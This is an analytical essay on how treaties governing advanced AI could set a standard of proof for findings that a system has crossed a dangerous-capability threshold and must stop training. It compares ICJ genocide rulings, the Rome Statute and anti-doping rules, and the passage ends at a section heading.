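# Writing a standard of proof into the trigger clauses of an AI treaty

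## What a trigger clause decides and what a standard of proof adds

A standard of proof is the degree of certainty that a decision-maker must reach before treating a fact as established. In England or the United States, a criminal court convicts only on proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil court hearing a claim for money needs only to find the claimant's version more likely than not. The same evidence could therefore be enough to win a civil claim but not to convict.

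A similar choice arises in treaties that researchers have proposed for advanced AI. Governments would let companies train more powerful systems until one turned out to have a dangerous ability, and training would then have to stop. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals and adds a "conditional AI safety treaty", under which a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks became unacceptable. No treaty in force in October 2026 appears to contain such a stop, but AI companies have written roughly similar rules for themselves. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the safety frameworks that developers published after a summit in Seoul, in which specified abilities are supposed to trigger tighter security or a pause in deployment.

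A capability trigger is a treaty provision that imposes duties once someone finds that an AI system can do a specified thing. The duty at issue here is a conditional halt, a stop to AI training that applies only after that finding. Whoever makes this trigger finding will almost always have incomplete evidence.

### The five parts of a trigger clause

The shortest such clause might read: "Training above 10²⁶ operations shall halt when an AI system can enable people with basic technical training to make a biological weapon." The number is the count of arithmetic operations used in training, the usual measure of a run's size. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report runs above that figure.

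Parties could easily sign this sentence, but an official applying it could not tell who checks, by what test, or how sure the checker has to be. A fuller version would be: "When the Technical Secretariat finds, on the balance of probabilities and after the tests in Annex A, that an AI system can enable people with basic technical training to make a biological weapon, each Party shall halt training above 10²⁶ operations on its territory."

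Here the capability threshold is the ability to give that kind of help, the measurement is the set of tests in the annex, the decision-maker is the Secretariat, the standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, and the consequence is the halt. The figure of 10²⁶ is part of the consequence because it determines which training must stop, not whether the system has the ability.

The example's threshold draws on one of Anthropic's, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes as the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use such weapons. Applying it depends on the meaning of "significantly", which the company did not quantify. Even a precise threshold needs a way to measure whether it has been crossed. The same assessment credits Anthropic with a fairly exact definition of another threshold, for a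 dramatic acceleration of AI progress, but faults the company for not explaining how it would measure the acceleration. xAI had the opposite gap in mid-2025. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), it had named the benchmarks it would run but not the scores that would call for a response.

Tests of AI systems produce shaky evidence. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines a system's capabilities as what it can do when testers elicit them optimally and supply enough resources, so a careless test can miss an ability that is there. Scholefield and colleagues note that changing the wording of a prompt can change the results significantly. They also report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a system that fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about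 biology falls well short of helping a novice build a weapon. He would prefer harder tests, such as a randomised controlled trial of whether non-experts could do it. A failed test is reassuring only if the testers drew out the system's best performance, which is difficult to show.

The decision-maker could be an expert body (a technical secretariat or panel that evaluates systems), a council of states or a court. In each case, the drafter must also settle whether its finding starts the halt automatically. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored 31 arms-control agreements on the strength of their verification. One of its six factors was whether an inspection follows automatically from its trigger or a state can delay or refuse it. This factor had more weight than the independence of the inspectors.

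The treaty also needs a way to end a halt. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses conditions for relaxing limits on AI. One is that a system above a given capability produces no harmful output while motivated testers spend a fixed time trying to extract some. Someone must be sure that this condition has been met, and the treaty could require a higher or lower degree of certainty for lifting a halt than for starting one.

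### Threshold, burden of proof and standard of review

People easily confuse the standard of proof with the threshold, since raising either one makes a halt less likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system crosses the threshold if at least 30% of novices who work with it can complete a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. Evaluators run a trial and estimate 34%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. If the error follows a bell curve and nothing else is known about the system, there is about a 66% chance that the true figure is 30% or higher. That is enough to begin a halt on the balance of probabilities, but not if the body ordering it must be 75% sure.

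Lowering the threshold to 20%, with nothing else changed, raises the chance that the system has crossed it to about 92%, which is enough for either body. A low threshold with a demanding standard can thus start a halt at about the same time as a high threshold with an easy one. But the threshold sets how much danger the parties will tolerate, while the standard divides up the risk of being wrong about whether a system has reached that point. Better testing reduces only that risk. With a standard error of 2 points, the chance that the system has crossed the original 30% threshold would be about 98%, and the choice of standard would hardly matter.

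The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence falls short. International courts generally place it on the party that relies on a fact, and *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice* separates this from the question of how much evidence is enough. Writers on AI policy disagree about who bears the burden. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove a system dangerous. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose proposals Scholefield and colleagues review, want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety", as firms in other high-risk industries do. They concede, however, that developers cannot yet show how their systems reach conclusions.

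Changing which side bears the burden of proof can reverse a result even if the standard stays the same. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (Farnelli, 2022) quotes the English judge Lord Denning on the balance of probabilities: if the probabilities are equal, the party with the burden has not discharged it. So if the evidence about a system is evenly split, the system is halted if its developer must prove safety, but not if the advocates of a halt must prove danger.

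The standard of review applies later, when a court examines a decision someone else has made. In the Upper Tribunal's *DC (trafficking)* (2019), a British immigration case, a government authority had to decide on the balance of probabilities whether a person was a victim of human trafficking. In one type of appeal, the tribunal weighs the authority's conclusion along with the other evidence. In another, it considers whether the authority's decision was rational, which it can be even if the tribunal would have decided differently.

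The same difference could arise under a trigger clause. The Secretariat might think it 55% likely that a system has the ability, while a court looking at the same file thinks it 45% likely. The halt stands if the court may ask only whether the finding was rational, but it falls if the court decides the question afresh, even though both bodies applied the balance of probabilities. A clause that sets only the Secretariat's standard therefore leaves open how the court will review the finding.

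### The ladder of standards

Lawyers usually arrange standards of proof from least to most demanding. The table gives rough percentages for them from *Legal Standards By The Numbers*, which surveyed 124 American trial judges between 2007 and 2012 and asked them to translate six legal standards into percentages.

| Standard | What it asks for | Average answer of the judges |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts that justify looking further | 42% |
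| Reasonable grounds to believe | Evidence that would lead a prudent person to believe the fact, though other conclusions remain possible | 50% (for "probable cause", the closest American term) |
| Balance of probabilities, or preponderance of the evidence | The fact is more likely than not | 54% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | The fact is highly probable | 73% |
| Fully conclusive evidence | The International Court of Justice's phrase for proof of charges of exceptional gravity | Not in the survey; presumably near the top |
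| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable doubt remains | 90% |

The percentages are illustrations, and most courts decline to adopt them. The US Supreme Court has described probable cause as "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages". Ireland's Legal Aid Board, in *Appendix I Standards of Probability and Assessment of Future Risk*, prints a chart of standards with a percentage scale and a warning that the values are only for scale. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) describes an exception, in which an appeals court in Washington, D.C., threw out a robbery finding in 2004 partly because the only witness had put her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. The majority relied on an older survey of judges to hold that this was too low. The dissenting judge called the search for a number a hunt for "fool's gold".

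The judges also disagreed a good deal around these averages, mostly about the lower standards. The standard deviation was 22.5 points for reasonable suspicion and 5.4 for preponderance. McCauliff (1982), in *Burdens of Proof*, put similar questions to federal judges. Of the 166 who answered on "reasonable cause to believe", 52 placed it at 30% and another 40 at 50%, while 21 of 171 said beyond reasonable doubt meant 100%. The newer survey found probable cause and preponderance less than five points apart, although in law probable cause is the lower standard. If a treaty used "reasonable grounds" for one measure and "balance of probabilities" for a harsher one, its decision-makers might treat the phrases as the same. The judges were American and the sample was one of convenience, so the figures for an international body could differ, but there is no obvious reason to expect a body drawn from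 many legal systems to agree more closely.

Defining a standard of proof with numbers does seem to affect decisions in a way that words alone do not. *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions* reviews experiments in which people received definitions of three standards. When the definitions included probabilities, verdicts for plaintiffs became rarer as the standard became stricter, but purely verbal definitions did not have that effect. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, reserves "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, yet respondents in a study described in the survey of judges took the phrase to mean between 65% and 75%. Communication worked best when the phrase and the number appeared together. This is a fair reason to print a number beside the phrase in a clause that scientists will apply and diplomats will read,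 whatever judges think of percentages.

Six levels of proof may be more than anyone can distinguish. Clermont, in *Procedure's Magical Number Three*, observes that standards of proof could in theory form a continuum but in practice divide into preponderance, clear and convincing evidence, and proof beyond reasonable doubt. Even these three are not universal. Farnelli describes clear and convincing evidence as an American standard for particular circumstances, and notes that judges in France, Italy and Germany instead use "intimate conviction", meaning that the evidence must persuade the judge personally, on rational grounds. He also reports that scholars read "fully conclusive evidence" as another wording for an existing standard. Negotiators could therefore agree on a phrase while each has a different degree of certainty in mind.

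### Trigger findings and breach findings

A breach finding is a decision that a state has violated the treaty, for example by letting a company continue training during a halt. A trigger finding establishes a technical fact about a system and does not imply wrongdoing, because a company could build a system that crosses the threshold while both it and its government comply fully with the treaty.

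That difference matters because a standard of proof determines how the parties share the risk of error, an idea McCauliff traces through decisions of the US Supreme Court. In an ordinary dispute over money, the two sides share that risk equally. Where the government brings a civil case that could wrongly ruin someone's reputation, some jurisdictions raise the standard so that the government carries more of the risk. A state accused of breaking a treaty can argue for a higher standard on similar grounds, and the International Court of Justice does require more certainty for graver charges. That particular reason to demand near-certainty does not apply to a trigger finding.

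Light evidence may still not always be enough for a trigger, because a mistaken halt would waste expensive work in every party's territory. But a mistaken breach finding harms one state that did nothing wrong, while a mistaken trigger finding spreads the burden over all the developers whose runs are large enough. A mistaken refusal to make a trigger finding leaves everybody exposed to a system with the dangerous ability. These differences are reasons to choose the two standards separately, and the standard for a trigger could well be lower.

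Careless wording can undo the separation. Under the short clause, training must halt "when an AI system can" do the dangerous thing. If a state keeps training and another state takes it to court, the accuser has to prove that the system had the ability, because otherwise there was no duty to halt. The court may demand the high certainty that suits a grave charge for that proof. Under the fuller clause, the duty begins "when the Technical Secretariat finds" the ability. The accuser needs to prove only that the Secretariat made its finding and that the state kept training, unless the treaty lets the court reopen the finding.

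### The drafter's options

A drafter who has settled the other parts of the clause can deal with certainty in six basic ways.

- Under silence, the treaty names no standard and the decision-maker picks one, as the International Court of Justice must, since neither its Statute nor its Rules mention the subject.
- With one fixed standard, a single phrase such as "balance of probabilities" applies to every finding.
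- A tiered standard requires little certainty for mild measures, such as extra testing, and more for a halt.
- An instruction to scale by gravity tells the decision-maker to ask for more certainty the more serious the allegation.
- A rebuttable presumption treats the capability as present once an easily measured sign appears, until someone disproves it.
- A voting rule starts the halt when a set share of a council's members vote for it, however sure each of them is.

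*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Regulators can apply that threshold far more easily than they can judge what a model can do, but it catches some harmless models and misses some dangerous small ones.

These options can be combined. A presumption still needs a standard, because the text has to fix how strong the developer's contrary evidence must be. A council can vote on an expert body's finding, in which case the experts need a standard even if the council has none. A drafter can also base successive steps on different capability thresholds instead of different degrees of certainty. For example, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends that developers in a government-led project report a capability well before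 it reaches the level of unacceptable risk. Each step needs its own finding, so a standard that works for a halt may be too strict for a report.

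## What a tribunal does when the treaty is silent

Treaties seldom name a standard of proof. The 1948 Genocide Convention does not, so judges at the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, have had to decide how sure they must be before finding that a state committed genocide. Their decisions are the best available guide to how judges would apply a trigger clause that requires a halt at a capability threshold but does not specify how certain they must be that the threshold was crossed.

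The Court's Statute gives judges little help. Article 53 comes closest to setting a standard of proof. It applies when one side does not appear or does not defend its case, and requires the Court to satisfy itself that the claim is "well founded in fact and law" before ruling for the other side. This rules out a win by default but leaves open how much evidence is enough. One judge could call a claim well founded when 55% sure of it, while another could insist on 95%.

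### How the Court scales certainty to gravity

The judges use gravity scaling, meaning that the more serious the allegation against a state, the more certainty they want before accepting it. The idea goes back to the Court's first case, *Corfu Channel* (1949), which Britain brought after its warships hit mines in Albanian waters. Britain argued, among other things, that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. The Court held that the evidence was not certain enough for so grave a charge. It still found Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships, because Albania watched the strait so closely that it must have known about the mines.

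In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the Court set out two standards of proof, without giving a figure for either. It required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity (paragraph 209), and applied this standard both to genocide itself and to whether the killers' acts counted as Serbia's. For the claims that Serbia had failed to prevent and punish genocide, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation (paragraph 210).

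*ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), a note by the law firm Akin, describes two earlier genocide rulings by the International Court of Justice. In the first, the Court found that a Bosnian Serb army committed genocide at Srebrenica in 1995 but did not attribute the army's conduct to Serbia. It held Serbia responsible only for failing to prevent the genocide and for not cooperating with the tribunal prosecuting it. In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), the Court found serious crimes on both sides but no proof of intent to destroy a group, and dismissed both states' claims.

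Intent is usually the hardest part of genocide to prove, because governments rarely write down a plan to destroy a people. Judges have to infer it from what the state did, and the Court accepts the inference only if it is the only reasonable one. *From Fact-finding To Fact-proving At The ICJ*, which Khan Khalid Adnan wrote before the Court's latest genocide judgment, describes the two requirements as together keeping findings of genocide rare.

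### The Gambia v. Myanmar

The current authority is *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, which the Court decided on 19 November 2026. The Gambia accused Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, in 2017 military operations that drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh. The Court agreed by nine votes to six. According to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026), the Court had never before found a state responsible for committing genocide.

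The judges reaffirmed both parts of the Court's earlier approach in paragraph 80, according to the international lawyer Marko Milanovic in EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026). He reports that genocide still requires fully conclusive evidence, and that the certainty needed still depends on how serious the allegation is. He adds that the Court has avoided the phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt" because it is associated with criminal trials, but that the two standards are indistinguishable in practice.

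Judge Charlesworth had invited the Court to take a different approach. At the hearings in January 2026, she and Judge Hmoud asked the parties about the difference between a state's responsibility and an individual's criminal guilt. *The Gambia v. Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal "Intent to Destroy"* (Opinio Juris, 2026) reports that this distinction came up mostly in arguments about the standard of proof. The general argument for a lower standard is that the Court cannot convict or imprison anyone, so it has less reason to be as cautious as a criminal court. The usual reply is that a finding of genocide disgraces a state for generations.

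Charlesworth also appears to treat the demand for fully conclusive evidence as peculiar to genocide. Milanovic thinks the Court would apply it equally to war crimes and crimes against humanity under its existing case law, and he points out that the Court has never confined it to genocide. If Charlesworth is right, a state accused of secretly training a model during a halt under an AI treaty would probably face some lower standard. If Milanovic is right, the judges would have to decide, without a precedent to follow, whether secret training is as grave as a war crime. A drafter who leaves the standard out therefore cannot predict how strong an accuser's evidence would have to be.

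Myanmar had kept investigators out and held much of the relevant evidence, so the Court drew conclusions more freely about matters that only Myanmar could know. Akin quotes this as "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact", an idea that also goes back to *Corfu Channel*. Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026) stresses that the Court's approach did not reverse the burden of proof or oblige Myanmar to disprove genocide.

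Just Security's *Proving Genocide* (2026), published during the hearings, explains that an accused state does not automatically lose if it brings no evidence, because the Court must still decide whether the accuser's evidence meets the standard of proof. But uncontradicted evidence is more likely to meet it, so the accused state has a tactical reason to answer, though no legal duty.

The same reasoning would help against a state that shut inspectors out of a data centre during a halt. If satellite images showed the cooling plant running at full load, a court could infer that training had continued unless the state offered another explanation. The reasoning would help less with a trigger finding, because a developer may not know whether its system can guide a novice through making a weapon, whereas Myanmar knew what its soldiers had done. A developer's refusal to allow tests suggests that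 it fears the result, which is weaker evidence than a refusal by someone who already knows the answer.

### Why nine judges and six judges disagreed

The six dissenters accepted that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations. But according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an unofficial guide to the judgment, they thought that forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation of the events, and that the majority had not ruled them out. They also accused the majority of lowering the threshold by accumulating contextual material, such as earlier discrimination and hate speech. The majority insisted that the standard was unchanged.

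Commentators divide along similar lines. Yuval Shany, an international lawyer interviewed in Weiss (2026), *'Completely incoherent': Legal experts slam divided ICJ genocide ruling*, thinks that the standard of proof is formally unchanged but that genocide has become easier to prove, because the Court now weighs a wider range of evidence together. Prospect's *Genocide, in all the circumstances* sides with the majority and doubts whether any circumstantial evidence could have satisfied the dissenters. According to Klamberg (2026), *The Only Reasonable Inference*, the judges agreed that a state can intend to destroy a group while also pursuing other aims, and disagreed only about which inferences the evidence allowed.

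Klamberg's account suggests that a well-chosen phrase will not settle hard cases. In the International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), fifteen judges applied the same phrase to the same case file and divided almost evenly. The judgment's layout also supports this view, with one paragraph on the standard of proof and 49 on the weight of the various kinds of evidence.

Similar disagreements could arise over an AI system. Suppose that novices who work with it do well on a harmless stand-in for making a biological weapon. The system may be able to help novices make a real one, but these novices may have been unusually skilled, the stand-in may have been easier than the real task, or the answers may have been in the training data. A body that borrowed the Court's test would find that the system has the ability only if it could rule out all the other explanations. It might never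 do so if it looked at each test separately. Those explanations would become harder to sustain if it considered the trial together with benchmark scores, expert interviews and reports of misuse, as the majority did with the evidence about Myanmar.

This problem is less severe for abilities that testers can observe. Testers can have a system attack a copy of a computer network and see whether it breaks in. Nobody can run the equivalent experiment with a real pathogen and a real novice, so the borrowed test would obstruct action most on biological weapons, where a mistaken refusal to halt could kill the most people.

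### What "gravity" would mean for a trigger

In the genocide cases, gravity means the seriousness of what one state says another has done. A trigger finding contains no such allegation, so a tribunal that wanted to follow the Court's method would first have to decide whether gravity meant the seriousness of the accusation, the burden of the halt or the danger of the system.

The most faithful reading of paragraph 209 is that the standard rises with the seriousness of the accusation, since the paragraph concerns charges against a state. With no accusation to weigh, the standard would stay at the Court's ordinary level, which the Court has never fixed but lawyers often take to be close to the balance of probabilities. A finding about an AI system could still imply an accusation. If a developer had certified that its system was below the threshold, a contrary finding would imply that the developer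 had been careless or had lied, and its government might then ask for more certainty. Oddly, the developer's own denial would have made the system's ability harder to establish.

Developers would probably want a tribunal to require more proof because a halt is costly. Courts do sometimes demand more proof because a decision will hurt someone who has done nothing wrong. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence before a state could commit a person to a mental hospital indefinitely, although commitment is not a punishment. A halt also hurts innocent parties, so the analogy is fair.

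But the cost of a halt has little to do with the system under test. If the treaty stops all training above 10²⁶ operations, a halt costs much more when twenty companies are training at that scale than when two are. The same test results about the same system might justify a halt one year and not the next. The standard would tend to rise as the industry grew, and the body would need economic forecasts to know how sure it had to be about a technical fact.

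If gravity means the danger of the system, it can push the standard of proof either way. A tribunal that copied the rule "the graver, the more certain" would require the most proof for the most dangerous abilities. Help with a pandemic pathogen would then be harder to establish than help with petty fraud. A body that followed the Court's wording could arrive at this result, even though hardly anyone would design a safety rule that way and a trigger finding has no accused state to protect.

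A tribunal that looked to the purpose of the treaty would instead act on weaker evidence as the possible harm grew. It could find support in the same judgment. As Akin explains, a state's duty to prevent genocide begins once it knows, or normally should know, of a serious risk that genocide will be committed, and the state may not wait until the crime is complete. The duty to investigate begins once there are reasonable grounds to suspect an offence. So the Court requires near-certainty to condemn a state for genocide but expects states to act against genocide on much weaker evidence. Lawyers could therefore cite *The Gambia v. Myanmar* in support of either a high or a low standard for a capability trigger.

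The invented trial from the discussion of thresholds shows how far apart the readings are. In that trial, a system crosses the line if at least 30% of novices can complete the stand-in task, and the estimate has a standard error of 10 percentage points. The percentages at the head of each column are also invented.

| Novices who succeed in the trial | Chance that the true figure is 30% or more | Accusation (50% needed) | Cost of the halt (75% needed) | Danger, copying the Court (90% needed) | Danger, as a precaution (30% needed) |
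|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 93% | Halt | Halt | Halt | Halt |
| 34% | 66% | Halt | No halt | No halt | Halt |
| 27% | 38% | No halt | No halt | No halt | Halt |

Only the strongest result leads to a halt on every reading. Evaluators would probably see results like the middle one most often near a threshold, since a system that has just acquired an ability will not produce overwhelming evidence of it. In the bottom row, the precautionary reading halts training of a system that probably lacks the ability. Some governments would accept that for a pandemic risk, and others would regard it as an abuse of the treaty.

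The readings of "gravity" also conflict most for the largest training runs. These runs are the most likely to produce a dangerous new ability, which is a reason to lower the standard of proof as a precaution, but they are also the most expensive to interrupt, which is a reason to raise it. A clause telling the body to scale the standard "according to gravity", without defining the word, would give it no way to resolve this conflict.

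The duty to prevent genocide is triggered by a risk, which suggests another way to word a trigger clause. In the bottom row of the table, evaluators could not say that the system has the ability, but they could be very confident that there is a substantial chance it does. If the clause required a halt upon "a serious risk that the system can" do the dangerous thing, even a strict tribunal might find the condition met. The drafter would then need to say how large a risk counts as serious, so there would still be uncertainty, now about the threshold.

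### What an expert body would do

A trigger finding would more likely come from a technical secretariat than from the Court, and a new secretariat would have no case law. Two United Nations bodies that investigated Myanmar show how much the standard of proof can vary between such bodies. According to Milanovic, the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission asked whether there were reasonable grounds to believe the facts, whereas the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar collected evidence to the standard of beyond reasonable doubt. These standards suited their purposes, since the Mission had to tell the United Nations what was happening and the Mechanism was preparing material for criminal trials.

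A secretariat that decides on halts resembles neither, so its staff would probably fall back on their own professional habits. Many scientists treat an effect as established only if chance alone would produce so strong a result less than 5% of the time. Under this convention, the evaluators in the trial above would report that the system had crossed the 30% line only if at least about 46% of the novices succeeded. On the table's assumptions, that amounts to requiring 95% certainty, a standard nobody would have debated as a legal question.

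Engineers who certify aircraft or reactors tend to make the opposite assumption, that a design is unsafe until tests show otherwise. Using the same 5% convention, they would clear the system only if fewer than about 14% of the novices succeeded. If between 14% and 46% succeeded, the scientists would report no proof of danger and the engineers would report no proof of safety. Whether training continued would depend on whom the secretariat had hired, or on which question its director had asked them. A treaty that doesn't specify a level of certainty can therefore also leave the burden of proof to chance.

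The choice would affect later court cases too. The judges in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* treated the Mission's lower standard as a reason for some caution, but they found its methods rigorous and relied heavily on its factual reports. They also gave the Mechanism's material considerable weight. As Aceris Law notes, they attached no value to the legal conclusions of outside bodies and made their own findings. If a state kept training during a halt and the treaty did not make the secretariat's finding binding, a court would probably treat the finding the same way, as evidence whose value depended on how carefully the secretariat had worked. Good records and independent replication could persuade judges even if the secretariat had acted on a modest degree of certainty.

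### The case for silence

The best argument for leaving the standard out is that judges have filled the gap with some skill. The Genocide Convention never mentions certainty, yet the Court has derived from it one standard for committing genocide, another for failing to prevent or punish it, and low thresholds for the duties to act and to investigate. The diplomats of 1948 could hardly have written all these standards in advance. Drafters of an AI treaty know even less about future tests and systems, and a standard that suits today's noisy evaluations might be a poor fit once evaluators can measure an ability precisely.

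The Court can also accept less proof when a case is urgent. The Gambia brought its case on 11 November 2019, and on 23 January 2020 the judges ordered provisional measures to protect the Rohingya and preserve evidence. For that order, they required only that the rights in question be plausible and face a real and imminent risk, not fully conclusive proof. The final judgment came just over seven years after the filing. A halt to training is closer to the provisional order, since it is temporary and meant to prevent harm while people find out more. A sensible tribunal might therefore ask for less certainty without being told to.

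Silence also avoids locking in a mistake. If the treaty sets too strict a standard, that standard stays until the parties amend the text, which can take years. The genocide cases show that judges can change course without an amendment. Several governments had long thought the Court's test for intent too severe, and *Maßstäbe für Völkermord*, in the German newspaper taz, reports that six of them, including Germany, France and the United Kingdom, intervened in 2023 to argue for more realistic requirements. If Shany is right, they got much of what they wanted even though neither the treaty nor the official standard changed.

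That last example also shows the problem with relying on judges. The governments had to wait for a suitable case and argue in it as outsiders, with no assurance that the court would agree. The dissenters thought the resulting change went too far, while the majority denied that the standard had changed. States need to know beforehand what will oblige them to stop their companies' work, and they cannot know this if the standard can change without the court acknowledging it. An open standard also lets interested governments press for the reading they prefer, and a young secretariat is less protected from that pressure than a court.

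The Court has a permanent bench, publishes its reasons and has built up its approach since 1949, so it is reasonable to let it choose the standard of proof for breach findings when a treaty is silent. Where the treaty sets a standard, the Court follows it, as it did in *Ukraine v. Russia* (2024) with a low threshold for starting an investigation. A secretariat making its first trigger finding would have none of that history. It might have weeks to decide, and its first finding could be the one that matters most. If negotiators cannot agree on a standard for the secretariat, they could at least require it to choose and publish one before it tests any system, while nobody yet knows whose training a strict or lenient standard would stop.

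## Treaties that tell judges how sure they must be

Some treaties set the standard of proof before anyone knows whose case it will affect. The Rome Statute does this most fully. States adopted it in 1998 to create the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals, not states, for genocide and other grave crimes. The Statute sets four levels of proof, and the consequences for a suspect become more serious with each level.

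### The Rome Statute's ladder

| Decision | Who makes it | What the Statute requires |
|---|---|---|
| Open an investigation (Articles 15 and 53) | The Prosecutor, who sometimes needs judges' approval | A "reasonable basis" to proceed |
| Arrest or summon a suspect (Article 58) | Pre-trial judges | "Reasonable grounds to believe" that the person committed a crime |
| Send the case to trial (Article 61(7)) | Pre-trial judges | Enough evidence for "substantial grounds to believe" it |
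| Convict (Article 66(3)) | Trial judges | Guilt "beyond reasonable doubt" |

Prosecutors need an investigation to collect strong evidence, so requiring strong evidence before an investigation could begin would prevent most investigations. The ladder of standards avoids this by requiring little evidence at the start, when the suspect also has little at stake.

At the International Criminal Court, the effect of the words "reasonable basis" depends on who brings the matter. When a state or the UN Security Council refers it, Article 53 obliges the Prosecutor to investigate unless there is no reasonable basis to proceed, so doubt leads to an investigation. When prosecutors act on their own initiative, Article 15 requires them to persuade pre-trial judges that a reasonable basis exists, so doubt prevents an investigation. A trigger clause could take either form. Under "shall halt if the Secretariat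 finds", developers could continue when the evidence is unclear, which leaves the public exposed. Under "shall halt unless the Secretariat finds no reasonable basis", they would have to stop.

Even with enough evidence, judges may order an arrest only if it appears necessary, for example to make sure the suspect attends trial or to stop further crimes. An AI treaty could likewise let the Secretariat choose a milder step, such as keeping a system off the market, if that would remove the danger.

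The Statute does not define its four phrases, so judges had to decide how they differed. In the Court's first case, against the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, they decided in 2007 that "substantial grounds" called for "concrete and tangible proof" of specific allegations. In 2010, when they authorised an investigation into the violence after Kenya's 2007 election, they described "reasonable basis" as the lowest standard in the Statute.

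In the Kenyan cases, many findings that met one standard of proof failed at the next. Judges summoned six suspects in 2011, which requires reasonable grounds, the same standard as an arrest. In 2012 they sent four to trial and found the evidence against the other two too weak. The prosecution then withdrew its charges against two of the four, and in 2016 the trial judges ended the case against the remaining two, partly because of weak evidence and interference with witnesses. The interference makes these cases an unfair test of how often findings fail at a higher standard. Still, governments would be wrong to assume that a halt is coming when a secretariat finds reasonable grounds to order extra tests.

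Judges can also apply the wrong standard of proof. In March 2009, two of three pre-trial judges refused to include genocide in the arrest warrant for Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, because genocidal intent was only one reasonable explanation of the evidence. They were in effect applying the International Court of Justice's test for a final judgment of genocide. The appeal judges reversed the decision in February 2010, since excluding every other reasonable explanation amounts to proof beyond reasonable doubt and Article 58 requires much less. The court issued a second warrant, for genocide, that July. The correction took sixteen months, but it would have been much harder to show that the refusal was a mistake if the treaty had contained no written standard.

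### Comfortable satisfaction in anti-doping cases

The Rome Statute requires the same standard of proof for genocide as for pillage at any given stage, whereas anti-doping rules adjust the standard to the accusation. Under Article 3.1 of the World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), which sports bodies worldwide apply from January 2027, an anti-doping agency must prove a violation to the hearing panel's "comfortable satisfaction". The panel must take into account how serious the accusation is, but the standard always lies above a balance of probabilities and below proof beyond reasonable doubt. Where the Code makes an athlete rebut a presumption, a balance of probabilities is normally enough. National agencies adopt the wording in their own rules, as New Zealand's Sport Integrity Commission does in its *Article 3*.

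This is gravity scaling with a minimum and a maximum standard of proof. If the American trial judges' averages are any guide, a panel could require anywhere from about 54% to 90% confidence. That range is wide, but it prevents a panel from finding a violation on suspicion alone or requiring near-certainty.

The Code is not a treaty. The World Anti-Doping Agency, a foundation under Swiss private law, issues it, and athletes accept it as a condition of competing. Article 4 of a 2005 UNESCO convention commits governments to the Code's principles, but the Code itself is not an integral part of the convention and is printed with it for information only. So no state owes another a duty to apply "comfortable satisfaction". The agency has therefore been able to revise the Code about every six years without asking parliaments to ratify anything, which will appeal to drafters who expect AI tests to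 change quickly. But a government could ignore a revised standard without obviously breaching the convention, and that would be a serious weakness in a treaty meant to stop training everywhere at once.

Appeals in international cases go to the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne, whose panels used the phrase in the 1990s, before the first Code adopted it. In 2005 a panel heard the case of Tim Montgomery, an American sprinter accused of doping without having tested positive. The lawyers disputed whether the agency had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. The panel thought the choice of standard made little, if any, difference when the allegations were so serious, and it banned him for two years after a fellow sprinter testified that Montgomery had admitted using a banned steroid. The case was decided under older rules, but it shows how a standard that rises with the seriousness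 of the allegation can come close to proof beyond reasonable doubt.

When an allegation is serious, a panel may also want more evidence about each individual. After the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, investigators described an organised Russian scheme to swap athletes' urine samples. The International Olympic Committee banned dozens of athletes for life, and 39 of them appealed. In February 2018 the arbitrators cleared 28 for lack of sufficient evidence and confirmed violations by the other 11, whose bans they shortened. The court's secretary general pointed out that the 28 had not proved their innocence. Much of the evidence about the scheme applied to all the cases, but the panels wanted proof that each athlete had taken part.

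The steps before the hearing may be more useful for a capability trigger. Under the Code, a positive test for most of the stronger banned substances leads to an immediate provisional suspension. The panel decides later, to its comfortable satisfaction, whether the athlete has broken the rules and how long the ban lasts. The system depends on a presumption that accredited laboratories followed the required procedures. An athlete can rebut this presumption by showing a departure that could reasonably have caused the result, and the agency must then prove that the departure did not cause it.

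A halt to training is more like a provisional doping suspension than a ban, since it is temporary and does not depend on fault. A treaty that required "comfortable satisfaction" before a halt would be applying the standard meant for bans. It could instead accredit testing bodies, start the halt on their result, and leave the harder question to a later hearing. That works in sport because chemists can detect a steroid reliably, but no test of whether an AI system can help a novice build a weapon is nearly as reliable.

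### Different duties under the Terrorism Financing Convention

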